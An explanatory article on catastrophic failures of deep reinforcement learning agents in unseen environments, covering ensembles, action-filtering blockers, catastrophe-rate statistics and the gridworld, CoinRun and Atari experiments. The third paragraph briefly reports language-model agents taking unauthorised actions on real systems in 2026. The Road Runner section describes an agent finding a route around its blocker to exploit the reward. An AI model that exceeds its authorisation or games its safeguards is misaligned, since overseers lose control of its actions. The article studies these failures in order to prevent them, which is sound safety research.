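# Reducing catastrophic failures of deep reinforcement learning agents in unseen environments

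## The problem: safe in training, dangerous in a new environment

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The method has produced strong players of Go, chess and video games, and researchers have also applied it to robots, vehicles and medical treatment.

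Much of the training takes place in simulators, where an agent can run into a danger and learn from it without causing real harm. But an agent that avoids every danger in its training environments can still fail to avoid the same kind of danger in a new one. "Environment" here means one instance of a task, such as one maze layout, one game level or one simulated patient. The obvious solution is to train on a very wide range of instances, but Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* that this is often impractical. The problem is therefore to make such failures rarer with a limited number of training environments.

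Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers reasoning models alongside games and control. In 2026, several agents built on language models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. OpenAI acknowledged this in its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026), and Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported similar actions by Anthropic's models. The experiments below involve games, simulators and robots, where researchers can define in advance what counts as a disaster.

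### The agent and its environment

At each step the agent is in some state, the current situation of its surroundings, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. An episode is a series of these steps, from a starting state until the agent reaches its goal, has an accident or runs out of time. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. Often the agent observes only part of the state, such as the nearby part of a map.

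The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect up to the end of the episode if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy these values obey the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over the randomness in the environment. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action after it. Many researchers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1. An agent that knew the exact values would only have to choose the action with the highest value in each state.

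DQN, short for deep Q-network, is one of two algorithms that recur in the experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes it as Q-learning combined with a deep neural network. The network is trained to estimate Q-values by repeatedly moving its estimate for an action towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

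Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that outputs the policy directly. It makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse, and it limits how far each update can move the policy. In their standard form, both algorithms represent a disaster only as a low reward, not as a different kind of outcome.

### A test on environments the agent has never met

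The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. To test generalisation, researchers add a probability distribution over initial states. If two mazes differ only in the positions of the walls, dangers and goal, the layout is part of the initial state, so drawing a new maze means drawing a new initial state.

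Kenton and colleagues adopted their test design from *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018). The experimenter samples initial states and splits them into two non-overlapping sets. The agent trains only on the first set. It then has a single episode in each environment of the second set, the held-out environments, and its network does not change during the test.

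For example, Kenton and colleagues used five-by-five grids, each with one lava cell and one goal cell. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, and stepping onto the lava gives −1. Either one ends the episode, which otherwise stops after fifty steps with a reward of zero. In one version, the agent sees the whole grid. In a harder version, it starts with a three-by-three view and uncovers the rest by moving around.

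Suppose that in one held-out grid the lava is directly to the agent's left and the goal is two cells to its right. Stepping left is worth −1, and every other action is worth +1, even a detour, because the agent can still reach the goal in time and this design does not discount later rewards. An agent that knew these values would easily avoid the lava, but a DQN agent has only estimates fitted to other layouts. If no training grid had the lava and the goal in this exact arrangement, training does not guarantee that the estimate for "left" will be the lowest. Ranking the actions wrongly on one step can be enough to end the episode in the lava.

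*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which calls this setting "zero-shot", gives two reasons for banning learning during the test. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms often need too much experience, or are too unsafe, to learn after deployment. And in high-stakes uses somebody will have to verify or audit the agent, an expensive process that would probably have to be repeated after every update. Catastrophes add a simpler reason, because an agent that learns about a particular lava cell by stepping onto it learns too late to avoid the harm.

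Kirk and colleagues also use a more general model than a distribution over initial states. In it, a context, such as the random seed of a game level, stays fixed for the whole episode and can influence the rewards, transitions and observations as well as the starting state. This covers cases that a rearranged grid does not, such as two patients who react differently to the same treatment, or a road surface on which the same braking has a different effect.

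### What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as new

A catastrophe is an outcome that the experimenters defined in advance as unacceptable. In the grid, it is stepping onto the lava. Running out of time is also a failure, but an acceptable one. Average reward can hide this difference, which matters greatly to anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent. If the agent gets +1 for completing the task, 0 for running out of time and −1 for a catastrophe, its average reward equals the solve rate (the share of held-out environments in which it completes the task) minus the catastrophe rate (the share that end in a catastrophe). An agent that solves 90% of the grids and steps onto the lava in the other 10% averages 0.8, and so does an agent that solves 80% and runs out of time in the rest.

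Held-out environments can be new in two ways. In a same-distribution test, the agent has not seen the environments before, but they are drawn from the same distribution as the training environments. In a shifted test, they differ systematically from the training environments, for example in layout or dynamics. Failure is more surprising in a same-distribution test, because the environments are of the same kind the agent trained on, but an agent that passes such a test has given only weak evidence about how it will behave after a shift.

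Nor is a shift one single thing. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate five parts of the interaction that may change:

- the initial states, including the arrangement of the scene
- the way the environment produces observations, for example through a noisier sensor
- the way the machine carries out the policy, for example at a lower numerical precision
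- the transitions from one state to the next
- the rewards.

In the benchmarks and experiments they examined, the ranking of methods depended on which part changed, and no method was best in every case. They conclude that strong performance under one shift does not establish robustness under another. Each study they mapped covered only some of the five parts, and none tested a change in the observations or in how the policy was executed. A claim that an agent is "robust to distribution shift" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which shift was tested.

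Catastrophes also differ in their timing. In the grid they are immediate, because the agent touches the lava one step after the wrong action. A delayed catastrophe becomes unavoidable several steps before it happens. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced to test generalisation. The agent runs and jumps from left to right towards a coin. In Kenton and colleagues' simplified version, lava is the only obstacle. An agent that jumps at the wrong moment lands in it a few steps later and cannot avoid it once in mid-air. A safeguard that reacts only at the last step is therefore too late, and the agent has to connect the danger with an earlier action that looked harmless at the time.

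### Ensembles, uncertainty and action filters

Many proposed remedies use an ensemble. Researchers train several networks separately on the same task, from different random starting weights, and then combine or compare their outputs. With DQN, they can average the Q-values or choose the action by vote. In the grid above, one network may wrongly rate "left" highest while the others rate it lowest, and the average then keeps the agent out of the lava. An ensemble helps only to the extent that its networks make different mistakes.

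Comparing the outputs of separately trained networks also gives a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack of data. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and are freer to disagree where data are missing. More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but not the randomness of a fair die, and an agent may face both kinds of uncertainty at once. High epistemic uncertainty can be a reason to slow down, choose a cautious action or call a human.

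An action filter, which some researchers call a "shield", checks each action the agent proposes at run time and may veto or replace it, without changing the agent's network. A blocker is an action filter that consists of a classifier, a network trained on past experience to recognise catastrophic actions. If the blocker rejects the agent's first choice, the agent can fall back on its second. But like the agent, the classifier has to generalise to environments outside its training data.

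### Where the question came from

For years the standard benchmarks could not have revealed the problem. Kirk and colleagues note that research on Atari games and on MuJoCo, a simulator of moving bodies, commonly tested an agent in the same environment it had trained in. An agent that had memorised a good sequence of moves could therefore score as well as one that had learned something general.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents eight safety problems as small grid tasks. The grid described above is directly based on one of them, the lava world. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, which is one cell higher or lower in the test. The DeepMind team trained Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and A2C, which learns a policy directly, for a million steps each. In the altered world their average returns were −72.5 and −78.5 respectively, although an agent gains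 50 points for reaching the goal and loses only 1 per step. Some agents ran straight at the lava. Others bumped into the same wall for the entire episode, which loses 100 points without any catastrophe, so one can't tell from the averages how often the agents died. The test was also harsh because the agents had trained on a single layout. Leike and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that if the agents had trained on many variants, the altered world would no longer require much generalisation.

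Research on overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples without learning what carries over to new ones, soon showed that varied training helps, but that an agent may need a great deal of variety. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes containing objects to collect and objects to avoid. All the agents reached the optimal training reward, but their rewards on held-out mazes varied widely, and those trained on only ten mazes did badly on every type of maze.

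In a further experiment, the researchers randomly reversed the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes, up to the point where agents could learn nothing except the individual mazes. Agents trained on small sets of mazes still earned close to the maximum reward, which they could only have done by memorising. A perfect training record is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave elsewhere. Adding randomness to the game, then a common precaution, did not reliably prevent or even reveal overfitting.

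In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, first circulated in 2018, Cobbe and colleagues also found substantial overfitting in CoinRun with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and noticeable overfitting even with 16,000. They cite *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) for the finding that generalisation in continuous control improves with the number of training seeds.

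These studies measured reward, but a low reward may mean either that the agent died or only that it was slow. In 2019, Kenton and colleagues combined the two lines of research by counting catastrophes in held-out environments as they increased the number of training environments.

Researchers still use such grids. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests an action filter on obstacle courses that change between training and deployment. It treats freeing a single cell as a major shift because the agent has trained on only one variant. The failure also persists in more realistic tasks and in algorithms designed for safety. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight commonly used algorithms of this kind on simulated patients with diabetes. Policies that kept clinical risk low for the training patients frequently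 violated safety margins on unseen patients, a loss the paper calls the "safety generalization gap".

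## How a catastrophe rate is measured

A lower catastrophe rate alone does not show that a method has made an agent safer. An agent that stands still never steps onto the lava, so its catastrophe rate is zero, but it never reaches the goal. Kenton and colleagues therefore reported both the catastrophe rate and the solve rate for every method they tested.

Suppose an agent solves 80% of the held-out environments, has a catastrophe in 10% and runs out of time in the other 10%. With safeguard A, it solves 88%, has a catastrophe in 2% and runs out of time in 10%. With safeguard B, it solves 60%, has a catastrophe in 2% and runs out of time in 38%. Both safeguards cut the catastrophe rate by four-fifths. With A, the agent solves the environments where it avoids a catastrophe, while with B it runs out of time in them and in a quarter of the environments it used to solve.

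In real experiments, a method can have fewer catastrophes but do worse at the task. Kenton and colleagues' blocker reduced catastrophes compared with plain DQN, but with more than 100 training grids it also solved fewer held-out grids, possibly because it blocked too many harmless actions. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) compared methods on simulated walking and running bodies. An existing method, CPQ, had the fewest total safety violations but failed to earn an acceptable reward.

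### What else a study has to report

Comparing an agent's catastrophe rates on the training and held-out environments helps show whether it failed to learn the task or failed to generalise. An agent with a rate of 0% on the training environments and 6% on the held-out ones has learned to avoid the danger but does not generalise. If the rates are 5% and 6%, the agent never learned the task properly, and longer training may help more than any safeguard. The safety generalization gap, which is the difference between the two rates, is 6 points for the first agent and 1 point for the second. The gap is misleading on its own, since an agent with a rate of 10% on both sets has no gap.

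A reader also needs to know how many held-out environments and independently trained agents were used, to judge how far chance could explain the result. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends that robot studies report at least task success, efficiency, constraint violations and their severity, and the variation between training runs. It also recommends reporting the tuning protocol, including the range of settings the researchers searched, and, where possible, the same measures under a distribution shift.

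### Reporting the trade-off

Comparing two methods by their catastrophe rates and solve rates is enough if one method is better on both, but often neither is. Action filters are harder to compare because their results also depend on a threshold. The filter, or blocker, estimates the probability that an action is catastrophic and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold the experimenters choose. A lower threshold prevents more catastrophes but also blocks more harmless actions. Experimenters can test each filter at many thresholds, plot its catastrophe rate against its solve rate as a curve, and then compare filters at the same solve rate.

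A useful baseline for such a curve is an agent that refuses to start in a random share of environments. If an agent with a solve rate of 90% and a catastrophe rate of 3% refuses one environment in nine at random, its solve rate drops to 80% and its catastrophe rate to about 2.7%. A filter that also solves 80% but has a catastrophe rate of 1% must be detecting some of the danger, while one with a rate of 2.7% is no better than random refusal.

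Kenton and colleagues used a related curve, the ROC curve, to judge how well an alarm predicts catastrophes in CoinRun. For each alarm threshold, it plots the share of catastrophes the alarm caught against the share of safe moments at which it went off. They calculated the curve from one episode in each of 1,000 held-out levels. An ROC curve doesn't depend on how common catastrophes are, so it can look good even when most alarms are false. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 moments precede a catastrophe, and the alarm goes off at 90% of those and 5% of the safe moments. It then gives 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

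Researchers can also set a safety limit and compare the performance of the methods that meet it. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) did this for seven safe reinforcement learning methods on simulated robot tasks. Their simulator gives the agent a cost for unsafe events, separately from the reward. They called a policy safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward won. An agent that stands still may count as safe under this rule, but it will rarely win. No method was best across all the tasks.

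### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an agent gets through 300 held-out environments without a catastrophe. Its true rate could still be above zero: an agent with a rate of 0.5% would pass this test 22% of the time. If p is the true catastrophe rate and the tests are independent, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

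(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent tests without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on its catastrophe rate is about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three", and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is about 1% after 300 clean tests, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. One catastrophe among the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take about 170 more clean tests.

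Engineers have long used this approach, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) calls "zero-failure testing". A rate of 1 in 10,000 is also a realistic target. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), it was the target probability of failure per demand for the safety protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. By the same calculation, showing with 99% confidence that a system meets this target requires about 46,000 tests without a failure.

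Some general formulas give much looser upper bounds. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses Hoeffding's inequality for the case where no failures are observed. In its standard one-sided form, the inequality gives a bound of about 7% after 300 tests without a failure, because it does not take into account that outcomes vary little when failures are rare.

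The rule of three assumes that test episodes are independent and that the test environments resemble those of later use. Both assumptions are easy to break. Three hundred episodes in ten mazes give less evidence than one episode in each of 300 mazes, because an agent that handles a maze once will probably handle it again. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states the second assumption strictly, requiring each test case to come up with the same probability as in real operation. Even 30,000 tests from the original distribution without a catastrophe therefore give no bound on the catastrophe rate after a shift. Random testing needs so many episodes to find rare events that some researchers search for failures deliberately, but the share of failures in such a search is not a catastrophe rate.

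### Comparing two methods

Now suppose a baseline agent has 30 catastrophes in 1,000 held-out environments and a modified agent has 15 in another 1,000. The rates are 3.0% and 1.5%, so the modification seems to have halved the danger. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.030 × 0.970 / 1000 + 0.015 × 0.985 / 1000) ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.66 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so the true reduction could be anything from 0.2 to 2.8 points. With 300 environments per agent and the same rates, the interval would include zero.

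Testing both agents in the same environments makes the comparison more precise, because some layouts are difficult for any agent and this difficulty cancels out. Only environments where exactly one agent has a catastrophe affect the difference. If 10 of the modified agent's 15 catastrophes happen in environments where the baseline also fails, the baseline alone fails in 20 environments and the modified agent alone fails in 5. The standard error then falls to about 0.50 points. If all 15 overlap, it falls to 0.38.

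To compare methods on the same environment, the simulator has to reproduce that environment exactly. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found that the driving simulator MetaDrive can place vehicles differently at every restart, even on the same map. Reusing a simulator across episodes also preserved some of its earlier state, so earlier episodes affected later results. They therefore kept the traffic fixed and started a new simulator for every episode. In another simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym, they could not reproduce the starting state at all and had to compare the methods on separate random samples.

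### Why one trained agent is not enough

The calculations so far concern particular trained agents, but a claim about a method concerns all the agents it might produce. Repeating the training with different random numbers can produce an agent with a very different catastrophe rate. Tetteh and Fleming trained ten agents with the same safety-constrained version of PPO on their hardest MetaDrive setting and tested each in 50 episodes. The catastrophe rates ranged from 14% to 60%, with a mean of 31.6%. The standard error of this mean is about 4.1 points when calculated from the spread between the ten agents. Treating the 500 episodes as independent gives about 2.1 points, which makes the result look about twice as precise as it is.

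Tetteh and Fleming also trained two sets of agents with the same configuration, and the sets' catastrophe rates differed by about 7 to 8 points at each of three difficulty levels. Many reported improvements are smaller than that. To include this variation in an interval, they used a bootstrap over training runs. They repeatedly drew agents at random from each group, with replacement, and recalculated the difference between the groups each time. The interval is the middle 95% of these differences.

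More test environments cannot make up for too few training runs. Testing three agents on 100,000 environments each gives a very precise rate for each agent, but still only three rates. With three agents per method, an exact one-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, even if every agent trained with the new method beats every baseline agent, because there are only 20 ways to divide six agents into two groups of three. With five agents per method, the minimum is 1/252. Tomilin and colleagues found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly as they added training runs up to five, and slowly after that. They settled on ten runs.

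Measuring how much the catastrophe rate varies between ensembles requires training even more agents. In CoinRun, Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents for each number of training levels and combined all five into one ensemble, so they could show the spread between single agents but not between ensembles. Five separate ensembles would have required 25 agents for each number of levels.

An average over training runs can also hide a bad agent, which matters because a user may deploy only one of the trained agents. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore reports the safety rate of the worst training run as well as the average. It tests ten agents per method in 1,000 episodes each, and reports the largest violation in any of the 10,000 episodes.

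### How test environments leak into training

A test on held-out environments is of little use if the agent has already trained on some of them, which can happen by accident. MetaDrive divides the requested seed by the size of its scenario pool and uses the remainder to pick the scenario. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, noticed that with the default pool of 100, their test seeds from 10,000 to 10,019 led to scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set. They enlarged the pool to 10,000 and presented the new results as held-out. But 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of zero, so the test seeds still led to scenarios 0 to 19. In a later paper, they acknowledged that the test scenarios came from the training pool. They could not measure the overlap because they had not recorded which scenarios the agents met in training.

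In a small grid, two seeds can generate the same layout by chance, so different seeds do not guarantee different environments. It is safer to save every training environment and compare its layout with the test layouts.

Information can also leak through the researchers' choices. Suppose they test 20 versions of an agent, all with a true catastrophe rate of 3%, on 300 held-out environments each. The average version will have 9 catastrophes. If the results vary independently, the best version will typically have about 4, a measured rate of 1.3% that is lower only by chance. The same bias arises when researchers choose a blocker's threshold on the environments they later use for the final result. They need a third set of environments for such choices, or at least fresh episodes afterwards. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* selects one saved version of each agent from ten-episode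 evaluations, then runs the 1,000 test episodes.

### What substitute measures hide

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often report the average return or the average cost instead. The average return lets solved environments offset catastrophes, as the earlier example with two agents averaging 0.8 showed. The average cost avoids this by leaving out the reward, but it still mixes harmless episodes with terrible ones. If nine episodes out of ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 200, the average is 20, which is safe by the limit of 25 in *CRAX*. Tetteh and Fleming use the same limit but call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, so by their definition this agent has a catastrophe rate of 10%. A low cost can also mean that the agent hardly moved, as in their racing task, where no agent completed a single stage of the route.

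A catastrophe rate based on accumulated cost can miss brief but severe failures. In Bullet Safety-Gym, each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the cost, and an episode counts as a catastrophe only after more than 100 steps of contact. A single violent collision that lasts one step therefore does not count. This rate cannot be compared with the share of grids in which an agent touches lava.

Other measures describe the training process. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines its violation rate as the share of training episodes whose cost exceeds the limit. *CSPO* (2026) counts the epochs, or rounds of training, in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit, and measures how quickly the agent returns below it. An epoch can pass this check even if some of its episodes were disastrous. These measures matter if training takes place in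 the real world, but they are poor evidence about new environments. After two million training steps in Bullet Safety-Gym, the two methods that Tetteh and Fleming compared had average training costs of 25.6 and 43.0. In the later evaluation, without the partly random actions used in training, their catastrophe rates were nearly the same, at 11.3% and 12.5%.

Measures of severity can mislead too. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* also averages how far the cost exceeds the limit, but only over the episodes with a violation. If nine episodes exceed the limit by 5 and one exceeds it by 50, the average is 9.5. A method that prevents all nine mild violations makes the agent safer but raises the average to 50. Other measures leave out severity. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an episode as a violation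 if it incurs any safety penalty, so a brief approach to an obstacle can count as much as a crash. The share of time in a safe range, a common measure for simulated diabetes patients, does not show how far blood glucose went outside that range.

The solve rate is no substitute for the catastrophe rate either, because a robot can complete its task while pressing too hard on an object or knocking something else over, and the usual definition of success often ignores this. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), robot policies that take images and written instructions as input had success rates close to the maximum on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, but still differed in safety. Even direct measurements of harm depend on the simulator. MuJoCo calculates contact forces only once per time step, which smooths out short, hard impacts, so a catastrophe defined by a force limit may go unrecorded.

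## Gridworld and CoinRun experiments with ensembles and blockers

Kenton and colleagues (2019) tested whether an ensemble or a blocker makes a standard agent safer in unseen environments. Both reduced catastrophes in small gridworlds but did not eliminate them. In CoinRun, where the danger is delayed, ensembling did not significantly reduce catastrophes, but disagreement among the agents helped predict some of them shortly before they happened.

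### The grid experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained agents on between 1 and 1,000 of the five-by-five maps described earlier, for a million episodes, until performance on the training grids had converged. They interpreted earlier work by Zhang and colleagues as showing that agents can generalise perfectly from 10,000 similar mazes, which left open what happens with far fewer.

The researchers tested plain DQN and five modified versions. The first used dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, to switch off a random 20% of the network's units during training. The second and third used an ensemble of nine DQN networks, one averaging their Q-values and the other taking a majority vote on the action. The fourth added a blocker to a single DQN network, and the fifth combined the blocker with the averaging ensemble.

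### What nine networks can and cannot correct

A blog post by the team's research group, OATML (2019), shows a real case of averaging in an unseen grid, with lava directly to the agent's left. One of the nine networks would have moved the agent onto the lava, but averaging the networks prevented this.

A simple calculation shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose each of nine networks prefers a catastrophic action to a safe one in 20% of dangerous states. If their errors are independent, a majority vote goes wrong only when at least five networks err at once. Summing over k = 5 to 9 wrong networks, the probability is

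Σ C(9, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9 − k) ≈ 0.02

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k networks out of nine. The ensemble errs about 2% of the time, a tenth of the rate for one network. But if all nine networks err in the same states, the vote goes wrong 20% of the time and the eight extra networks have achieved nothing.

Real ensembles probably fall in between. Suppose all nine networks err together in 10% of dangerous states, and each errs independently in about 11% of the rest, so that each network's total error rate is again 20%. The vote then goes wrong about 10% of the time. Adding more networks would barely help, because nearly all the remaining errors are shared. In practice, networks are likely to share some errors because they learn from the same grids, even though they start from different random weights. An arrangement missing from the training set is missing for all of them.

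Averaging and voting can also lead to different actions. Suppose five networks value "left" at 0.85 and "right" at 0.80, while the other four value "left" at −0.90 and "right" at 0.80. The vote is five to four for "left", but the average for "left" is only about 0.07, so an averaging ensemble goes right. Averaging lets a minority of networks that predict a very bad outcome override a majority with a slight preference, but it also gives more weight to a single network with a wildly wrong estimate.

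Both rules pick the top-ranked action even when the agent's networks disagree, so neither makes the agent cautious in those cases. How an agent should act under such uncertainty is a theoretical question.

### The blocker step by step

The blocker is a separate network, and Kenton and colleagues trained and used it as follows:

1. While the DQN agent trains, the researchers store every state it was in and the action it took there, with a label of 1 if a catastrophe occurred and 0 if not.
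2. After the agent has finished training, they train the blocker on these examples to estimate p, the probability that an action in a given state is catastrophic.
3. In a held-out grid, the blocker checks the action with the highest Q-value and blocks it if p is above a threshold, here 0.5.
4. The agent then proposes the action with the next-highest Q-value, and this continues until an action passes.
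5. If no action passes, the episode ends.

Training the blocker minimises the binary cross-entropy. If p is the probability the blocker gives to an action being catastrophic, the action contributes −log p to this loss when it is catastrophic and −log(1 − p) when it is harmless. Confident mistakes therefore increase the loss the most. With natural logarithms, a catastrophic action contributes about 0.1 if p is 90%, but 2.3 if p is only 10%.

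Labeling the data takes no extra work, because the simulator records every step onto the lava. The agent also produces examples of catastrophes throughout training, because it explores by taking some actions at random.

Each grid has only one lava cell, so at most one move can be catastrophic in any state. If the blocker rejects two moves in the same state, at least one rejection is a false alarm, and if an episode ends because the blocker rejected every action, several were. A false alarm on the step onto the goal cell can also keep the agent from reaching the goal, because the agent may step aside, return and be blocked again until its fifty steps run out.

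### Results with 1 to 1,000 training grids

Kenton and colleagues published their results as curves, so values read from them are approximate. On held-out partial-view grids, the rates are roughly between 0 and 10% for catastrophes and between 20% and 80% for solves.

After training on 1,000 grids, plain DQN performed close to optimally on them but still stepped onto the lava in some held-out grids. Most of the modified versions had fewer catastrophes than plain DQN, even with very few training grids. No version solved every held-out grid.

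Agents with the full view solved more grids than agents with the partial view, but had similar catastrophe rates. This suggests that hidden lava was not the main cause of catastrophes. Even the three-by-three view includes all the cells next to the agent, so an agent that stepped onto lava could see it beforehand and still ranked the actions wrongly.

With more than 100 training grids, the single network with a blocker solved fewer held-out grids than plain DQN. OATML's summary that the modifications do not harm the share of grids solved is therefore too favourable to the blocker on its own. The drop may appear only above 100 grids because agents trained on fewer grids solve less to begin with, so false alarms can prevent fewer successes. The curves show the blocker at only one threshold, so it is unclear from them whether a higher threshold would have recovered some of the lost grids.

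The workshop version of the study plots only the mean over nine random seeds. These means support the broad finding that the modifications help, but they are not enough to rank methods whose curves lie close together.

### Where the blocker came from

The blocker comes from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), where it had a different purpose. It was meant to let an agent learn a task without causing a single catastrophe even during training, as an agent trained in the real world would have to. Trial and error alone cannot achieve this, because the agent has to try a catastrophic action, or a similar one, to learn that it is bad.

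Saunders and colleagues therefore had one of the researchers watch a slowed-down Atari game frame by frame for the first four and a half hours of training. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a classifier to imitate these decisions, which took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed. To avoid missing any catastrophes, they could start with a very low value for the classifier's threshold and raise it only until the agent could learn the game.

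Losing an Atari game harms no one, so the researchers had to choose which outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. An agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

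With the blocker, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders had no catastrophes and still played well. Although the Pong blocker had learned from only one agent, it also stopped every catastrophe by agents with different network designs, an agent that used a different learning algorithm, and an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them did not work as well. Agents that received a large negative reward for each catastrophe caused far fewer, but never stopped causing them completely. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the Pong agent attempted a catastrophe that the blocker then prevented. While the agent was still learning, it made such attempts in about 1.2% of episodes. The rate fell to 0.3% when they stopped the learning, and to zero when they also made the agent always choose its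 most probable action. Making it choose that way while it was still learning did not help.

The researchers concluded that the agent was forgetting. Once the agent avoids a danger, it gets no new examples of that danger, and later updates can erase what it learned. Forgetting cannot explain the catastrophes in the held-out grids, where the agent's network no longer changes.

### Road Runner and the cost of human labels

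Deaths were harder to prevent in Road Runner. The blocker reduced them from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 50, but did not eliminate them. An earlier version of the blocker had failed. In this game, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by going on to the second. The earlier blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It went to the top right corner of the screen and waited there for its pursuer, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

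Saunders and colleagues suspected the blocker failed because this position looked unlike its training data. They spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

This was still the same game, not a held-out environment. The situations changed because the agent's behaviour changed, and the reward pushed the agent towards whatever the blocker failed to recognise. Kenton and colleagues' test was easier in this respect because their agent was no longer learning, so it could not learn to exploit gaps in its blocker.

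The other obstacle was human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which makes a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had the agent been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A safer agent thus makes its own blocker more expensive to train.

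Space Invaders posed a similar problem. After the first penalties, the agent stayed to the left of all the barriers and rarely produced examples of shooting the middle or right one. Collecting these examples would have taken an estimated 70 hours of labelling, so the researchers started some episodes in other positions. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, they estimated that their method would take a year or more of human time.

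The blocker still took far less labour than constant supervision. In a short 2018 conference version, Saunders and colleagues report labelling about 40,000 Space Invaders frames in four hours, and estimate that supervising all 5 million training frames would have taken 125 hours. At their labelling rate, it would have taken 500 hours, unless the two figures count frames differently.

Kenton and colleagues needed no human labels because they let the agent experience catastrophes in simulation. But their blocker, like the original, helps only against catastrophes that the agent can avoid by changing its action at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues had deliberately chosen such catastrophes, and contrasted them with losing a point in Pong, where the agent may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

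### CoinRun: no significant reduction from ensembles

In CoinRun, the agent cannot correct its mistake at the last moment because, according to OATML, a jump can take about five steps to land in the lava.

Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of CoinRun levels (10, 25, 50 and 200) and combined each group of five into an ensemble. Even 200 levels is few for CoinRun, where Cobbe and colleagues had found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000. Combining the agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes on held-out levels, and dropout did worse. The experiment had only one ensemble for each number of levels, so it cannot rule out a small benefit.

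The researchers' main conjecture is that delayed dangers are harder to generalise about. In the grid, the lava is right next to the agent when it chooses the wrong action. In CoinRun, the agent must use its speed and distance from the lava to judge whether a jump will clear it, and the result comes several steps later. If all five agents have learned this relation badly from a few levels, averaging will not correct the error.

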